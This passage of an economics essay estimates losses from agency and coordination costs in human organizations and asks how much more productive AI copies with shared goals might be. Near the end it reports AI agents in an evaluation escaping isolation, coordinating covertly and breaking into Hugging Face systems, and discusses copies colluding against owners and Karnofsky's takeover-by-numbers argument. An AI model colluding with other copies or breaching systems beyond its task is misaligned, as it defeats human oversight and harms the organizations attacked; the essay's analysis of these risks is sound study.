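No single office uses less of both inputs than D. But if D processed half its applications the way A does and half the way B does, it would need 16 staff (the average of 10 and 22) and 8 scanners (the average of 12 and 4). That is 80 percent of each input it uses now, so D scores 0.80. If D used this combination with all its current staff and scanners, and could expand without becoming less efficient, it could process 1,250 applications, an output multiplier of 1.25.

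With more offices, a computer searches for the best mixture. It assigns each office *i* a weight *w*ᵢ of at least zero and finds the smallest fraction θ for which

Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ ≤ θ*x* for every input, and Σ *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ ≥ *y* for every output

where *x* and *y* are the inputs and outputs of the office under examination. The mixture has to produce at least as much as that office with no more than θ of its inputs. For D, the weights are one-half each on A and B.

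Office C shows one weakness of the method. It employs 40 people but gets a perfect score because no other office uses only three scanners. It may be badly overstaffed, but DEA has no comparable office to measure it against. Inflated scores like this are more common with many inputs or small samples.

Data errors can also show up as inefficiency in DEA. Suppose A had 14 staff that week but left four temporary workers off its records. With the correct number, D's score would be 0.87. A clerical error in another town would therefore account for a third of D's apparent inefficiency. A lucky week at A would have the same effect, because basic DEA has no term for luck.

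### Separating inefficiency from luck

Stochastic frontier analysis, which two groups of economists introduced in 1977, does have such a term. It assumes that output *y* depends on inputs *x* according to

ln *y* = ln *f*(*x*) + *v* − *u*

where *f*(*x*) is the frontier. The term *v* is noise, such as luck and measurement error, and can be positive or negative. The term *u* is inefficiency, which is never below zero because it can only reduce output. A producer's efficiency is *e*^(−*u*).

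Researchers observe only the combined residual, *v* − *u*, and use the shape of its distribution to separate noise (*v*) from inefficiency (*u*). Noise alone would spread producers evenly above and below the average. Inefficiency can only lower performance, so it adds a long tail of poor performers. The longer that tail, the higher the estimated inefficiency.

For an individual producer, the split between inefficiency and noise is an educated guess. Suppose an office's output is 26 percent below the frontier, and that inefficiency and noise vary about equally across offices, each with a spread parameter of 0.2 on the logarithmic scale. Under the usual assumption that inefficiency, *u*, follows half of a bell curve, the model attributes a loss of about 17 percent to inefficiency and the rest to noise.

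The model counts bad luck as inefficiency when luck is lopsided, as when a few offices lose a month to floods and none has an equally good month. If inefficiency is spread evenly around its average, with as many unusually good offices as bad ones, the model counts most of it as noise. And if every office wastes exactly 20 percent, there is no tail, and both methods give every office a perfect score.

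### Scores for banks, hospitals and local governments

Allen Berger and David Humphrey (1997) reviewed 130 frontier studies of banks and other financial institutions in 21 countries. For American banks, the average efficiency score was 0.72 in studies that used DEA and similar methods, and 0.84 in studies that assumed a formula for the frontier, as stochastic frontier analysis does. Taken literally, these scores imply output multipliers of 1.39 and 1.19. The gap is consistent with DEA counting noise as waste.

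A newer meta-analysis by Francesco Aiello and Graziella Bonanno (2018) makes that explanation doubtful. It combined 1,661 estimates from 120 papers on banks and found lower scores in studies that assumed a formula. Scores also depended on the number of banks and variables in a study, and on whether researchers treated deposits as an input or an output. Much of the variation in published scores therefore comes from researchers' choices.

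Hospitals are hard to compare because one that treats sicker patients needs more nurses for the same number of admissions. Bruce Hollingsworth (2008) reviewed 317 studies of health care, most of them based on data envelopment analysis (DEA), and concluded that public provision may be more efficient than private provision in some settings. Aliasghar Kiadaliri and colleagues (2013) combined studies of Iranian hospitals and found an average efficiency score of about 0.85, with lower averages in larger samples. DEA tends to produce that pattern even if the hospitals are equally good, because adding a hospital can lower the others' scores but never raise them. Aiello and Bonanno (2019) combined studies of local governments and found that efficiency scores varied with the method.

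Average scores of 0.7 to 0.85 are common, but part of the shortfall comes from factors such as old buildings or a scattered population, not from conflicting interests.

### Productivity gaps within an industry

Chad Syverson (2011) reviewed research on total factor productivity, which is output relative to a weighted combination of labor, capital and materials. Within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, a plant at the 90th percentile produced on average 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as one at the 10th percentile. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow (2009) found ratios above five in China and India.

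Some of these gaps reflect differences in price rather than efficiency. Most data record sales in money, so an airport bakery that charges $3 for a loaf appears 50 percent more productive than an equally efficient bakery in town that charges $2. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) tested this by measuring physical output for products such as concrete and plywood. The gaps were slightly larger than in the sales data, because efficient plants tended to charge less. High prices therefore do not explain the gaps in those industries, though they could still matter a lot for products that differ in design or reputation.

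Differences in quality can also hide good management. In one company, Karl Taylor and co-authors found that a new quality-control practice reduced daily defects but generally lowered measured productivity, so the change would have looked like a failure to anyone who counted only the quantity produced.

Competition seems to narrow the gaps. Syverson (2004) found that concrete plants were more productive on average, and varied less in productivity, in markets with many plants close together. Concrete is too heavy to haul far, so an unproductive plant can survive if it has no competitors nearby. The result fits Leibenstein's claim that competitive pressure makes people work harder, but it may only mean that competition closes unproductive plants.

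*The New Empirical Economics of Management* (Bloom, Lemos et al., 2014) estimates that management practices account for about a quarter of productivity gaps, both within and between countries. If that holds for Syverson's American plants, and the quarter is measured on a logarithmic scale, differences in management would make the more productive plants 1.18 times as productive as the less productive ones. However, good managers may also choose better technology and attract better staff, so comparisons between existing firms can attribute the effects of technology and staff to management.

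Takeovers offer evidence on what happens when a plant's management changes. Sadun, Schuh and colleagues (2025) found in *Management and Firm Dynamism* that better-managed firms improve the performance of the plants they acquire. But as with buyouts, the buyers choose their targets, so some of these plants might have improved anyway.

### Consultants in Indian textile plants

In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues ran a randomized trial of free management consulting at 17 textile firms near Mumbai. Consultants from a large consulting company spent about a month diagnosing problems at every plant in the trial, including those in the comparison group. At the randomly chosen plants, they stayed another four months to introduce 38 practices that are routine in well-run factories, such as recording why looms stopped and keeping yarn in labeled stores.

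Productivity at these plants rose by 17 percent in the first year, through fewer defects, smaller inventories and more efficient production. The researchers estimated that the changes added about $300,000 a year to a plant's profit, while the consulting would have cost about $250,000 at market rates. Within three years, the firms that received help had also opened more plants.

A gain of 17 percent means that the plants had been producing about 15 percent less than they could have (1 − 1/1.17). The random assignment makes this much better evidence than a frontier score, but the sample was very small, and an earlier version of the study put the gain at 11 percent. The result also measures the gain from only one set of practices, so the plants may still have been far from the frontier.

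*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) reports that nine years after the experiment, the original plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but still used significantly more of them than the comparison plants did. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few to other firms. Two of the most common reasons for dropping a practice were that a manager had left and that the directors had no time for it.

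### Lack of information or conflicting interests

The first study attributed the owners' failure to adopt these practices mainly to a lack of information. J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* calls the evidence for this explanation speculative, but the explanation is plausible. Many owners had never heard of daily factory meetings or standard operating procedures. They knew that other factories measured defects but did not believe that doing so would raise their own profits. The owners' families ran the firms and kept the profits, so the usual conflict between shareholders and top managers cannot explain why they passed up $300,000 a year. Competition did not correct the mistake either, because well-managed rivals had too little managerial time to expand easily.

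Some of the practices the owners learned, though, were ways to deal with conflicting interests. They included performance rewards for staff, and IPA's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India* credits part of the increase in output to new incentive schemes for workers. Better records also made it easier for owners to check on their plant managers, and the earlier version of the study found that owners then let those managers make more decisions.

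If everyone in a plant had wanted what the owner wanted, the incentive schemes would have been unnecessary, but the labeled yarn store would have been just as useful, because even a loyal clerk can mistakenly order yarn that is already in stock. The study does not estimate each practice's effect separately, so the 17 percent cannot be divided between agency costs and coordination costs.

The follow-up also found that the Indian plants lost some practices because the person who ran them had left, which can happen even where everyone is well motivated. This complicates Leibenstein's argument that managers knew what to do but lacked the motivation, which he based on the fact that some of the factories his international advisers had visited went back to their old methods within a year or so. Directors who say they have no time may be telling the truth, or they may lack interest.

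An experiment in Pakistan shows how conflicting interests can block a useful idea. David Atkin and colleagues (2017) invented a way to cut material for soccer balls with less waste, and gave the necessary tool to a random group of manufacturers. After 15 months, very few were using it. The manufacturers paid their cutters by the piece, so the cutters gained nothing from saving material and lost money while they learned the slower new method. Some cutters misled the owners about how well the tool worked.

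The researchers then offered one cutter and one printer at some of the firms about a month's earnings if they could show the owner that they knew how to use the new technology. Adoption rose significantly. The owners already had the technology, but many had lacked an employee with an incentive to tell them the truth about it.

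## Why the estimates cannot be added up

The headline figures for each kind of loss cannot be added together because they are percentages of different things. Guard labor made up 26 percent of the American labor force in 2002. Meetings, email and chat take up 57 percent of the time people spend in Microsoft's office programs. American banks fell 28 percent short of the efficient frontier in studies that used DEA, and fraud examiners estimate that organizations lose 5 percent of revenue to fraud. Adding these figures gives 116 percent, or 119 percent with the newer guard labor count by Petach and Wilson.

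The estimates add up to more than 100 percent of what an organization could produce, so the sum must be wrong even if every figure in it is right. Leaving out communication lowers the total to a more believable 59 percent, but most of the same errors remain.

### Percentages of different things

Suppose a bakery would sell $600,000 worth of bread a year if nobody made mistakes. It spends $360,000 on flour, power and other supplies and $180,000 on wages, which leaves a profit of $60,000. One year, careless staff burn $6,000 worth of bread. The table shows that loss as a percentage of five amounts.

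| Compared with | Amount | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $600,000 | 1.0% |
| Purchases | $360,000 | 1.7% |
| Value added (sales minus purchases) | $240,000 | 2.5% |
| Wages | $180,000 | 3.3% |
| Profit | $60,000 | 10.0% |

If a bakery is worth ten times its yearly profit, losing a tenth of that profit for one year lowers its value by 1 percent, while losing a tenth every year lowers it by 10 percent. A loss in firm value is therefore hard to convert into a share of yearly output without knowing how long the loss will last.

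Official statistics allow a rough conversion from revenue to value added for the US economy. Gross output is mainly a measure of sales, including the sales between businesses that GDP leaves out (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *Gross Output by Industry*, 2025). In the second quarter of 2026, private industries had, at an annual rate, gross output of $50.1 trillion (St. Louis Fed, *Gross Output by Industry*, 2026) and value added of $29.1 trillion (St. Louis Fed, *Value Added by Industry*, 2026). A loss of 5 percent of revenue would therefore equal about 8.6 percent of value added.

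The communication figure has the opposite problem, because it is a share of the time spent in Microsoft's programs, which is only part of the working day. Someone who uses them for four hours of an eight-hour day, and communicates for 57 percent of that time, spends 29 percent of the day communicating in them. The published shares add up to exactly 100 percent, so No Jitter, a website about workplace communications, presumes that they ignore multitasking, such as editing a document during a meeting.

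### Counting the same loss twice

Suppose a permit office processes 80 applications a week, while the best office with the same resources processes 100. Of the missing 20, shirking accounts for 8 and lost files for 7. The other 5 are missing because the manager pockets the wages of an employee who does not exist. A frontier study would find a gap of 20 percent, a study of shirking 8 percent and a fraud audit 5 percent. Each figure is correct, but their sum of 33 percent overstates the loss because the frontier gap already includes the shirking and the fraud.

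Categories of working time can overlap too. Suppose that in an office of ten people, two supervisors talk to colleagues all day and the other eight employees do so for a quarter of the day. Supervision takes 20 percent of all working time and communication takes 40 percent. Together they take 40 percent, not 60, because all the supervisors' time also counts as communication.

Trade between firms can lead to a less obvious kind of double counting. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* points out that goods bought from other firms account for about half of revenue, so a problem in one firm affects others. If every firm wastes 1 percent of its output, higher supply costs add another half a percent, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of about 2 percent of final output. Converting a loss from revenue to value added already makes this adjustment, so converting 5 percent of revenue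 to 8.6 percent of value added and then applying a multiplier for links between firms counts those links twice.

### Transfers and useful spending

Overpayment is a transfer, so a survey that asks only buyers about it records their loss but not the sellers' gain.

A transfer can still matter to the organization that pays for it. If the treasurer of a food charity steals 5 percent of its budget, the charity can buy 5 percent less food, even though the treasurer spends the money elsewhere. The theft belongs in an estimate of what the charity fails to achieve, but most of it is not lost output for the whole economy.

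Guard labor and communication time are gross figures that measure what organizations spend but not what the spending achieves. Suppose a factory pays an inspector $50,000 a year, and she prevents $80,000 worth of spoiled goods. The factory gains $30,000 by employing her, but a gross measure of waste would count her salary as a $50,000 loss. Axios' *Here's why you can't get any work done* (2023) similarly interprets Microsoft's 57 percent figure by contrasting communication with "real work".

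Bowles and Jayadev suggest subtracting the cost of guard labor from national income, just as statisticians subtract the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. They note that about one American employee in five did guard labor, not counting prisoners and the unemployed, while wear on equipment and buildings equaled about a tenth of GDP. This is a reasonable way to measure the income people have left to enjoy. But a country would not necessarily produce more without guard labor, just as a factory would not gain if it stopped repairing its machines.

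### Different benchmarks

Suppose a clerk handles 60 files a day. He would handle 72 on piece rates and 90 if he cared about the work as much as the owner does, while the best clerk in the office handles 80. His shortfall against these benchmarks is 17, 33 and 25 percent, respectively. The three percentages add up to 75, although he is at most a third below any benchmark.

A frontier also leaves out the losses that all firms share. Jensen and Meckling argued that competition does not eliminate agency costs, because a firm can survive if its competitors' agency costs are at least as high as its own.

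### How proportional losses combine

Two losses may not add up even when both are shares of the same potential output. Suppose a workshop could make 100 good chairs a week. Its workers are slow and make only 80, and 20 percent of those are defective. That leaves 64 good chairs, so the combined loss is 36 percent instead of 40. For losses *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the combined loss is

1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…

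Each loss of 20 percent has an output multiplier of 1.25, and removing both multiplies output by 1.25 × 1.25, or 1.56.

The formula works only if each loss takes the same share of whatever the other losses leave. If 20 percent of a firm's employees supervise and 20 percent are idle, the combined loss is 40 percent when the two groups are separate and 20 percent when they are the same people.

The formula gives a loss of 78 percent and a multiplier of 4.6 when applied to the four headline figures at the start. Unlike a loss of 116 percent, a loss of 78 percent is possible, which makes the result more misleading. Multiplying does not correct for mixed denominators, double counting or useful spending.

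### When cutting one cost raises another

Suppose a factory has 100 employees, each of whom could produce one unit a day. Supervisors produce nothing, but the more supervisors there are, the less the other employees shirk.

| Supervisors | Production workers | Output lost to shirking | Units produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 30% | 70.0 |
| 5 | 95 | 15% | 80.8 |
| 10 | 90 | 10% | 81.0 |
| 20 | 80 | 5% | 76.0 |

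If a factory with 90 production workers and ten supervisors moved all the supervisors to production, shirking would rise to 30 percent and output would fall from 81 units to 70. The estimate that supervision costs nine units of output assumes that everyone would make 0.9 units after the move, as each production worker does now. An estimate of one cost therefore holds only as long as the other costs stay the same.

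A researcher who measures supervision and shirking in the same factory at the same time can add the two losses. With ten supervisors, the factory loses ten units to supervision and nine to shirking, or 19 percent of its potential. Combining the supervision loss of the strictest factory with the shirking rate of the most lenient one would give a loss of 44 percent (1 − 0.8 × 0.7), although no factory in the table loses more than 30 percent. Adding the number of American supervisors to the absence rate of Indian teachers, whom hardly anyone checked, would be the same mistake.

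Bowles and Jayadev found that whole countries also combine these costs differently. In their model, small changes in guard labor have very little effect on growth when a country already has the amount that maximizes growth. The factory in the table is in a similar position, since cutting its supervisors from ten to five lowers output by only 0.3 percent.

Other remedies also reduce one loss but increase another. Competitive pay led callers to sabotage colleagues in *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*. Audits in Punjab made purchases more expensive.

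### One weak step can spoil the rest

A small failure can cost much more than its share of the work. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer 1993) models production in which every step has to go well. The name refers to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components but exploded because cold weather made its O-ring seals malfunction.

In a simplified version without machinery, a product requires *n* tasks, with one worker for each. If *B* is output per worker when nobody makes a mistake, expected output is

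*nB* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

where each *q* is the share of the product's value that one worker preserves on average. A worker with a *q* of 0.95 might ruin one product in 20, or take 5 percent off the value of every product.

If ten workers each have a *q* of 0.95, their team achieves 60 percent of its potential. If each has 0.99, it achieves 90 percent. If nine have 0.99 and the tenth has 0.5, it achieves 46 percent, so one careless worker in ten cuts the team's output by about half. Kremer notes that clothes with slight flaws sell at half price. A bad seam that took 2 percent of the sewing time can therefore halve a shirt's value.

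The benefit of fixing one step also depends on how well the other steps are done. Raising one worker's *q* from 0.9 to 1 adds 9 percent of potential output if the other nine workers are at 0.99, but only 1.3 percent if they are at 0.8. Fixing several problems together can add more than the sum of the gains from fixing each alone. The chair workshop would gain 16 good chairs by eliminating either slow work or defects, but 36 by eliminating both.

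In another version of Kremer's model, workers perform the tasks in sequence and can discard a faulty product before putting more work into it. A late mistake is then more expensive than an early one. If each of ten stages costs $10, ruining the product at the first stage wastes $10, while ruining it at the last wastes $100. It therefore makes sense to give the later stages to more skilled workers. Kremer's example is Rembrandt's studio, where assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before Rembrandt added the face and hands.

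Kremer was trying to explain why incomes differ between countries, and his *q* stands for skill. But a worker who skips a check out of laziness can do as much damage as one who doesn't know how to do it. His evidence is indirect. The model fits facts such as secretaries earning more at investment banks than at retail banks, but he acknowledges that each fact could have other causes.

Many jobs are also much less interdependent than building a space shuttle. A badly fitted windshield spoils one car but does not reduce the value of the other installers' work. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) builds on a more flexible version of the model, in which activities differ in how strongly they depend on each input. The O-ring model justifies looking for weak steps in a particular organization, but not multiplying every estimated loss by a fixed number.

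### Which estimates get published

Researchers tend to study a reform where somebody expects it to work. Suppose a new pay scheme would raise output by 20 percent in ten firms and by 2 percent in 90 others. The average gain across all 100 firms would be 3.8 percent. If only the ten firms with the most to gain tried the scheme, researchers would report a gain of 20 percent.

Small trials can exaggerate effects even without this kind of selection. Suppose the true gain is 5 percent and the trial's standard error is 4 percentage points. An estimated gain is statistically significant only if it is at least about 8 percent. If journals publish only significant gains, every published estimate of this effect will be too high.

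Companies that sell a remedy, such as Grammarly, also have a reason to publicize large losses.

Selection can also make losses look too small, for example if the worst-run firms refuse to let researchers in. The direction of the overall bias is therefore uncertain, but adding more estimates will not remove it.

### Explaining one broad estimate at a time

A better method is to start with one broad estimate, convert it to a share of potential output, and use narrower estimates to explain it. For example, conventional plywood mills produced 6 to 12 percent less than the cooperatives, partly because they employed extra foremen, who made up about 6 percent of their labor. Adding the two figures would count the foremen twice. Subtracting the 6 percent from the gap leaves at most about 6 percentage points for all other causes.

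If the narrow estimates add up to more than the broad one, some of them may overlap, come from different conditions or be wrong. If they add up to less, the gap may reflect luck or unmeasured equipment rather than shirking.

Researchers can combine two estimates if the second starts from the benchmark used in the first. The permit office that processes 80 applications a week is 20 percent below the best office, which processes 100. If the best office uses 10 percent of its staff to keep the others working, it could process 111 a week if nobody needed watching and those people processed applications instead. The first office's 80 applications are 72 percent of that, for a loss of 28 percent and an output multiplier of 1.39. The 10 percent has to come from the best office because a national average would include offices with very different amounts of supervision and shirking.

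## How large an advantage AI copies with shared goals could have

The best permit office in the last example used a tenth of its staff to keep the others working. An office run by many copies of one AI system, all pursuing the same goal, could have that tenth process permits too. Its advantage depends on how much of the loss in human organizations comes from conflicting aims, rather than from problems that would remain even among copies that agreed about everything.

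Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued early on that the advantage is large. He considered software that imitates a person's brain closely enough to do that person's work. An organization could save a copy of a loyal, well-rested worker, run as many duplicates as it needed, and delete each one before it tired or its values changed. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. He called a group of such copies a superorganism if its members would accept deletion to serve the group's aims.

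*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) applied similar reasoning to AI systems that do not imitate a brain. Copies with the same goal would avoid the 1/*N* problem, because each would work as if it kept the whole harvest, however many copies there were.

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai concluded that a company without most of the internal costs that limit growth could take over much more of the economy. He thought some countries might even put all their productive resources under one AI system to outcompete other countries. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel imagined copies of an AI chief executive replacing all 30,000 of Google's middle managers and passing what they learn to a central copy.

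Together these writers' case rests on five claims:

1. Copies of one AI system share goals.
2. Shared goals remove agency costs.
3. Agency costs in human organizations are large.
4. Copies do not have new costs of similar size.
5. Human institutions do not reduce their own agency costs in the meantime.

Patel also expects "approximately no miscommunication" between copies. That would remove much of the coordination cost too, but shared goals alone do not guarantee it.

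### Whether copies would share goals

Copies can agree with one another and still disagree with their owner. Patel expects the conflict between a firm's managers and its shareholders to get worse, because AI managers would know everything about the firm and shareholders would know almost nothing. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that developers may be able to design AI agents that don't want to shirk, but cannot be sure what those agents are trying to achieve. An owner who wants a more productive company therefore needs copies that share her goals, while AI systems acting against humans would need only to agree among themselves.

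Running the same software does not guarantee that AI copies share goals. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that a copy with a different initial prompt might have very different goals. In its example, one copy of Anthropic's model Claude privately aims to divert a user to Copenhagen, and another copy has to offer it a deal. Copies with the same prompt can also have conflicting goals. If a company tells every copy to maximize its own division's sales, the copies will compete for the budget as human managers do.

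A security incident in July 2026 shows how hard it is to tell whether copies share a goal. About 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, set up a message board, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Some appeared to give up their own chance of completing the task to help the group. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) explain that the agents may have cared about the group's success for its own sake, or may have cooperated because it served a goal they happened to share. In the second case, they would stop cooperating if their interests diverged. In Perrault and Wilder's experiments, changing the task description could dramatically change a model's behavior.

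Shulman's remedy for diverging values is to test copies in staged situations and regularly replace them with fresh ones from the same saved state. Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that this would be expensive, because copies that adapt to different tasks learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they learned into one mind. A single version that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist.

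Choosing how often to replace copies is like the shop owner's choice of how much to check. Suppose a copy needs two hours to learn the details of a project. If the company replaces it after 20 hours of work, it spends 10 percent of its time learning. Waiting 200 hours cuts that to 1 percent but gives the copy's values ten times as long to drift. Patel avoids the problem by assuming that the central copy can absorb everything the others learn. If he is right, frequent replacement wastes little, but if Hanson is right, it brings back losses much like those from staff turnover.

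### Whether conflict or complexity costs more

Hanson also argued that people with identical values can still coordinate badly, and that property rights, contracts and trade already deliver most of the gains Shulman describes. For example, even a copy with no loyalty to a group could agree before its creation to stop running when it can no longer pay for its computing power. Contracts work well when anyone can check whether the terms are met, as in this case, but much less well where there is moral hazard.

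Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a related doubt in a discussion with Dai. He found Dai's argument compelling for AI systems that do what their overseer intends, but objected that copies would still know different things. Dai replied that most of the harm from private information comes from conflicting interests. A seller cannot learn the most a buyer would pay by asking him, because the buyer gains by naming a low figure. Copies with the same values could ask each other and get an honest answer, and Dai thought that having to pass information between them would be a much smaller problem.

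Shah was not convinced at first. In the large companies where he had worked, he had not felt at odds with the company's aims, but he had found its plan too big and complicated to understand. Explaining such a plan could take a great deal of effort even if the staff were loyal. Dai suggested splitting the company into divisions that run like separate firms, with a chief executive who steps in only when coordination is worth the trouble. Because the divisions would share values, they could also charge each other efficient prices instead of trying to profit from one another.

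Dai also pointed to Hanson's list of apparent inefficiencies in firms, most of which seem to involve conflicting interests. Shah then said he was more convinced that such conflicts do significantly more harm than other problems. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because Hanson had not explained which other factors make coordination fail.

Shah may have conceded too easily, since Hanson did not estimate the cost of any item on his list. Existing measurements do not show that conflicting interests are much more costly than other problems. They caused most of the tree planters' loss of about 17 percent, but not most of the American sales agents' loss of at least 13 percent. Both studies covered people who work alone, so neither tested the problem Shah described, in which thousands of people try to follow one complicated plan.

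### Which losses would disappear

The table sorts the losses reported in earlier studies by what would remove them. "Copying" means an organization can duplicate a trained worker, whatever that worker's goals are.

| Loss | Estimated size | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Effort withheld by tree planters and windshield installers on fixed or hourly pay | 17–18% of output | Shared goals |
| Employees' extra idle time compared with the self-employed | 3.4% of time at work | Shared goals |
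| Supervision that enforces discipline | 4–11% of the wage bill | Shared goals |
| Theft by shop staff | Under 0.5% of sales | Shared goals |
| Lobbying inside the organization | Unknown | Shared goals |
| Distorted financial decisions | 2.3% of company value | Shared goals, if copies share the owners' goals too |
| Staff turnover in small shops | 6% of wages | Copying |
| Sales techniques that colleagues had not learned | At least 13% of sales | Copying |
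| Missing management practices in Indian textile plants | 15% of output | Mostly copying |
| Bad timing among six rope pullers | 8% of potential output | Neither |
| Police call handlers and radio operators in separate rooms | 2% slower response | Neither |
| Fraud by outsiders against the US government | Part of the 3–7% lost to all fraud | Neither |

Some rows could reasonably go in a different category. Part of the sales agents' loss came from embarrassment about asking for help, which shared goals might remove. Better communication software could also shrink the losses marked "neither", but not to zero, because two copies that need the same file would still have to find out which of them is using it.

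Software would also avoid some idle time for reasons unrelated to its goals. *Not Working at Work* (Burda, Genadek and Hamermesh, 2016), an earlier version of the American diary study, found that once employees had been at work for about six hours, the share of time they spent not working rose as the day got longer. Boredom or fatigue may explain this, and fatigue affects even devoted employees.

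### Low, middle and high estimates

A usable estimate has to describe one organization and count each loss once. Suppose discipline takes up a share *s*₁ of its labor, its workers withhold a share *s*₂ of their remaining output, and self-serving decisions, office politics and theft waste a share *s*₃ of what is left. Removing all three multiplies output by

1/[(1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)(1 − *s*₃)]

| | Low | Middle | High |
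|---|---|---|---|
| Labor spent on discipline | 4% | 7.5% | 11% |
| Output lost to withheld effort | 3.4% | 10% | 18% |
| Output lost to self-serving decisions, politics and theft | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| **Output multiplier** | **1.09** | **1.26** | **1.71** |
| **Equivalent extra staff per 1,000 people** | **90** | **260** | **710** |

The middle estimate is that 1,000 AI copies with shared goals would do the work of about 1,260 equally skilled people in an ordinary organization, assuming every copy has enough equipment and useful work.

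For discipline, the low and high figures are the ends of the earlier range based on managers' pay, and the middle figure is the midpoint. For withheld effort, the low figure is the gap in idle time between employees and the self-employed, the high figure comes from the windshield installers, and the middle figure is a rough compromise between them.

The losses from self-serving decisions are the weakest part of the estimate. The gain of about 6 percent in factories after leveraged buyouts makes 5 percent plausible. The 20 percent in the high case is a guess that assumes a fifth of an organization's work goes into projects that serve a department head rather than the organization.

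The high case also combines heavy supervision with heavy shirking. Few organizations are likely to have both, so 1.71 is closer to an upper limit for ordinary workplaces than to a typical value. A ministry where most people worked hard on useless reports could exceed 1.71, but none of the studies measured such a case.

Copying would increase these multipliers. If an organization loses 3.8 percent of its potential output to turnover, like the 100-employee company in the earlier example, and 13 percent because its staff do not learn from their best colleagues, removing both losses would multiply output by about 1.19. The middle estimate would then rise from 1.26 to 1.51. The gain could be much larger where a few workers are far better than the rest, since a company could copy the best one. This advantage comes from duplicating skill, so an organization of copies that disagreed with each other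 would have some of it too.

### New costs, and human institutions that improve

AI copies with shared goals would lose their entire advantage if they had new losses as large as the ones they avoided. Those new losses would have to reach about 8 percent of potential output in the low case, 21 percent in the middle case and 42 percent in the high case.

AI copies could create new losses by making similar mistakes. If three human reviewers each miss a tenth of the faults in a design, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one fault in a thousand, but three identical copies may all miss the same tenth. Hadfield and Koh warn that such errors do not cancel out across an organization, or even across several companies that use the same system. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that briefly cut the value of shares by about $1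 trillion.

Copies that all act alike also cannot spread their risks. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) shows this with a model in which every instance of an AI system takes the same action in each period. Suppose a risky investment doubles its money in a normal year and loses everything in a crisis, while a safe one keeps its value. After nine normal years and one crisis, a group that always puts everything into the risky investment has nothing. A group that splits its money evenly between the two every year has about 19 times what it started with (1.5⁹ × 0.5). Copies can share goals without acting alike, for example by agreeing to divide the money, so the danger is greatest when they all fail to notice the same risk.

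Large organizations also struggle to use local knowledge, whatever their members want. A café manager knows what the neighborhood likes, but headquarters may not. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that advanced AI will reduce this problem by turning such knowledge into data that headquarters can store and process. But a company run by people can also use AI this way. *The Headless Firm* (2026) adds that AI lowers the cost of buying from other firms as well as the cost of coordinating work inside one.

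AI copies with shared goals would compete with human institutions that already use AI to check accounts, compare prices and summarize reports. If AI tools let a human organization avoid a third of each loss in the middle case, the multiplier would fall from 1.26 to 1.17. The multiplier could fall further if the organization handed whole departments to AI systems, but the organization would then start to resemble the AI copies it competes with.

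### Compared with the number of copies

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems no more capable than humans could be dangerous because of their number. He assumes that training the first such system takes 10³⁰ computer operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. Whoever trained the system could then use the same amount of computation to run copies for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each.

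That many copies would be over 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, over 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky adds that the copies could earn money to rent more computers, which might soon bring the number of copies into the billions.

The gain from shared goals is small compared with numbers like these. The middle multiplier would make 300 million copies as productive as about 380 million people, and the high one would make them as productive as about 510 million. Doubling the number of computers would raise output more than either multiplier would. Shared goals matter most when the two sides are similar in size, as when 1,000 copies compete with a company of 1,200 people.

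Karnofsky's argument depends on the copies cooperating, because 300 million systems with separate aims would not act as one side. The multipliers also understate how much disagreement weakens humanity as a whole, because they come from individual organizations, where contracts and bosses already limit conflict. The world's five billion working-age people belong to rival companies and states, and the workplace studies did not measure how much that rivalry weakens them.

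### Why the advantage may grow with size

A fixed multiplier of 1.26 implies that goal-sharing copies have the same relative advantage in a shop as in an army. If human losses rise with size, as Dai assumes, the multiplier should rise too. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, illustrate this with a model in which output per worker in a firm of *m* workers is

*F*/*m* = *L* × *e*^(φ*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^*y* × 1/(1 + *m*)

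*L* is competence, or how good workers are at their tasks. The next term is the gain from dividing the work, which rises quickly in a small firm and then levels off. In the example, φ is 1.75. The last two terms describe how much workers build on what their colleagues do and how thinly they have to spread their attention. Coordination ability, *y*, determines which is stronger. It covers both communication and conflicting interests, so it combines coordination costs with agency costs.

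If *y* is below 1, output per worker eventually falls as the firm grows. It is highest at a size of

φ/(1 − *y*) − 1

Imas and colleagues give human specialists a *y* of 0.75, which makes the best firm size six workers. A human coordinator in their example has a *y* of 0.97, and a firm with that average would do best with about 57 workers. If *y* is above 1, output per worker keeps rising with firm size, so there is no best size.

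Suppose a human firm has a *y* of 0.75 and a firm of AI copies with the same size and competence has a *y* of 0.97. The other terms in the formula cancel out, so the AI firm produces (1 + *m*)^0.22 times as much. The table sets output per worker in the six-person human firm at 100.

| Workers | Human firm (*y* = 0.75) | AI firm (*y* = 0.97) | AI advantage |
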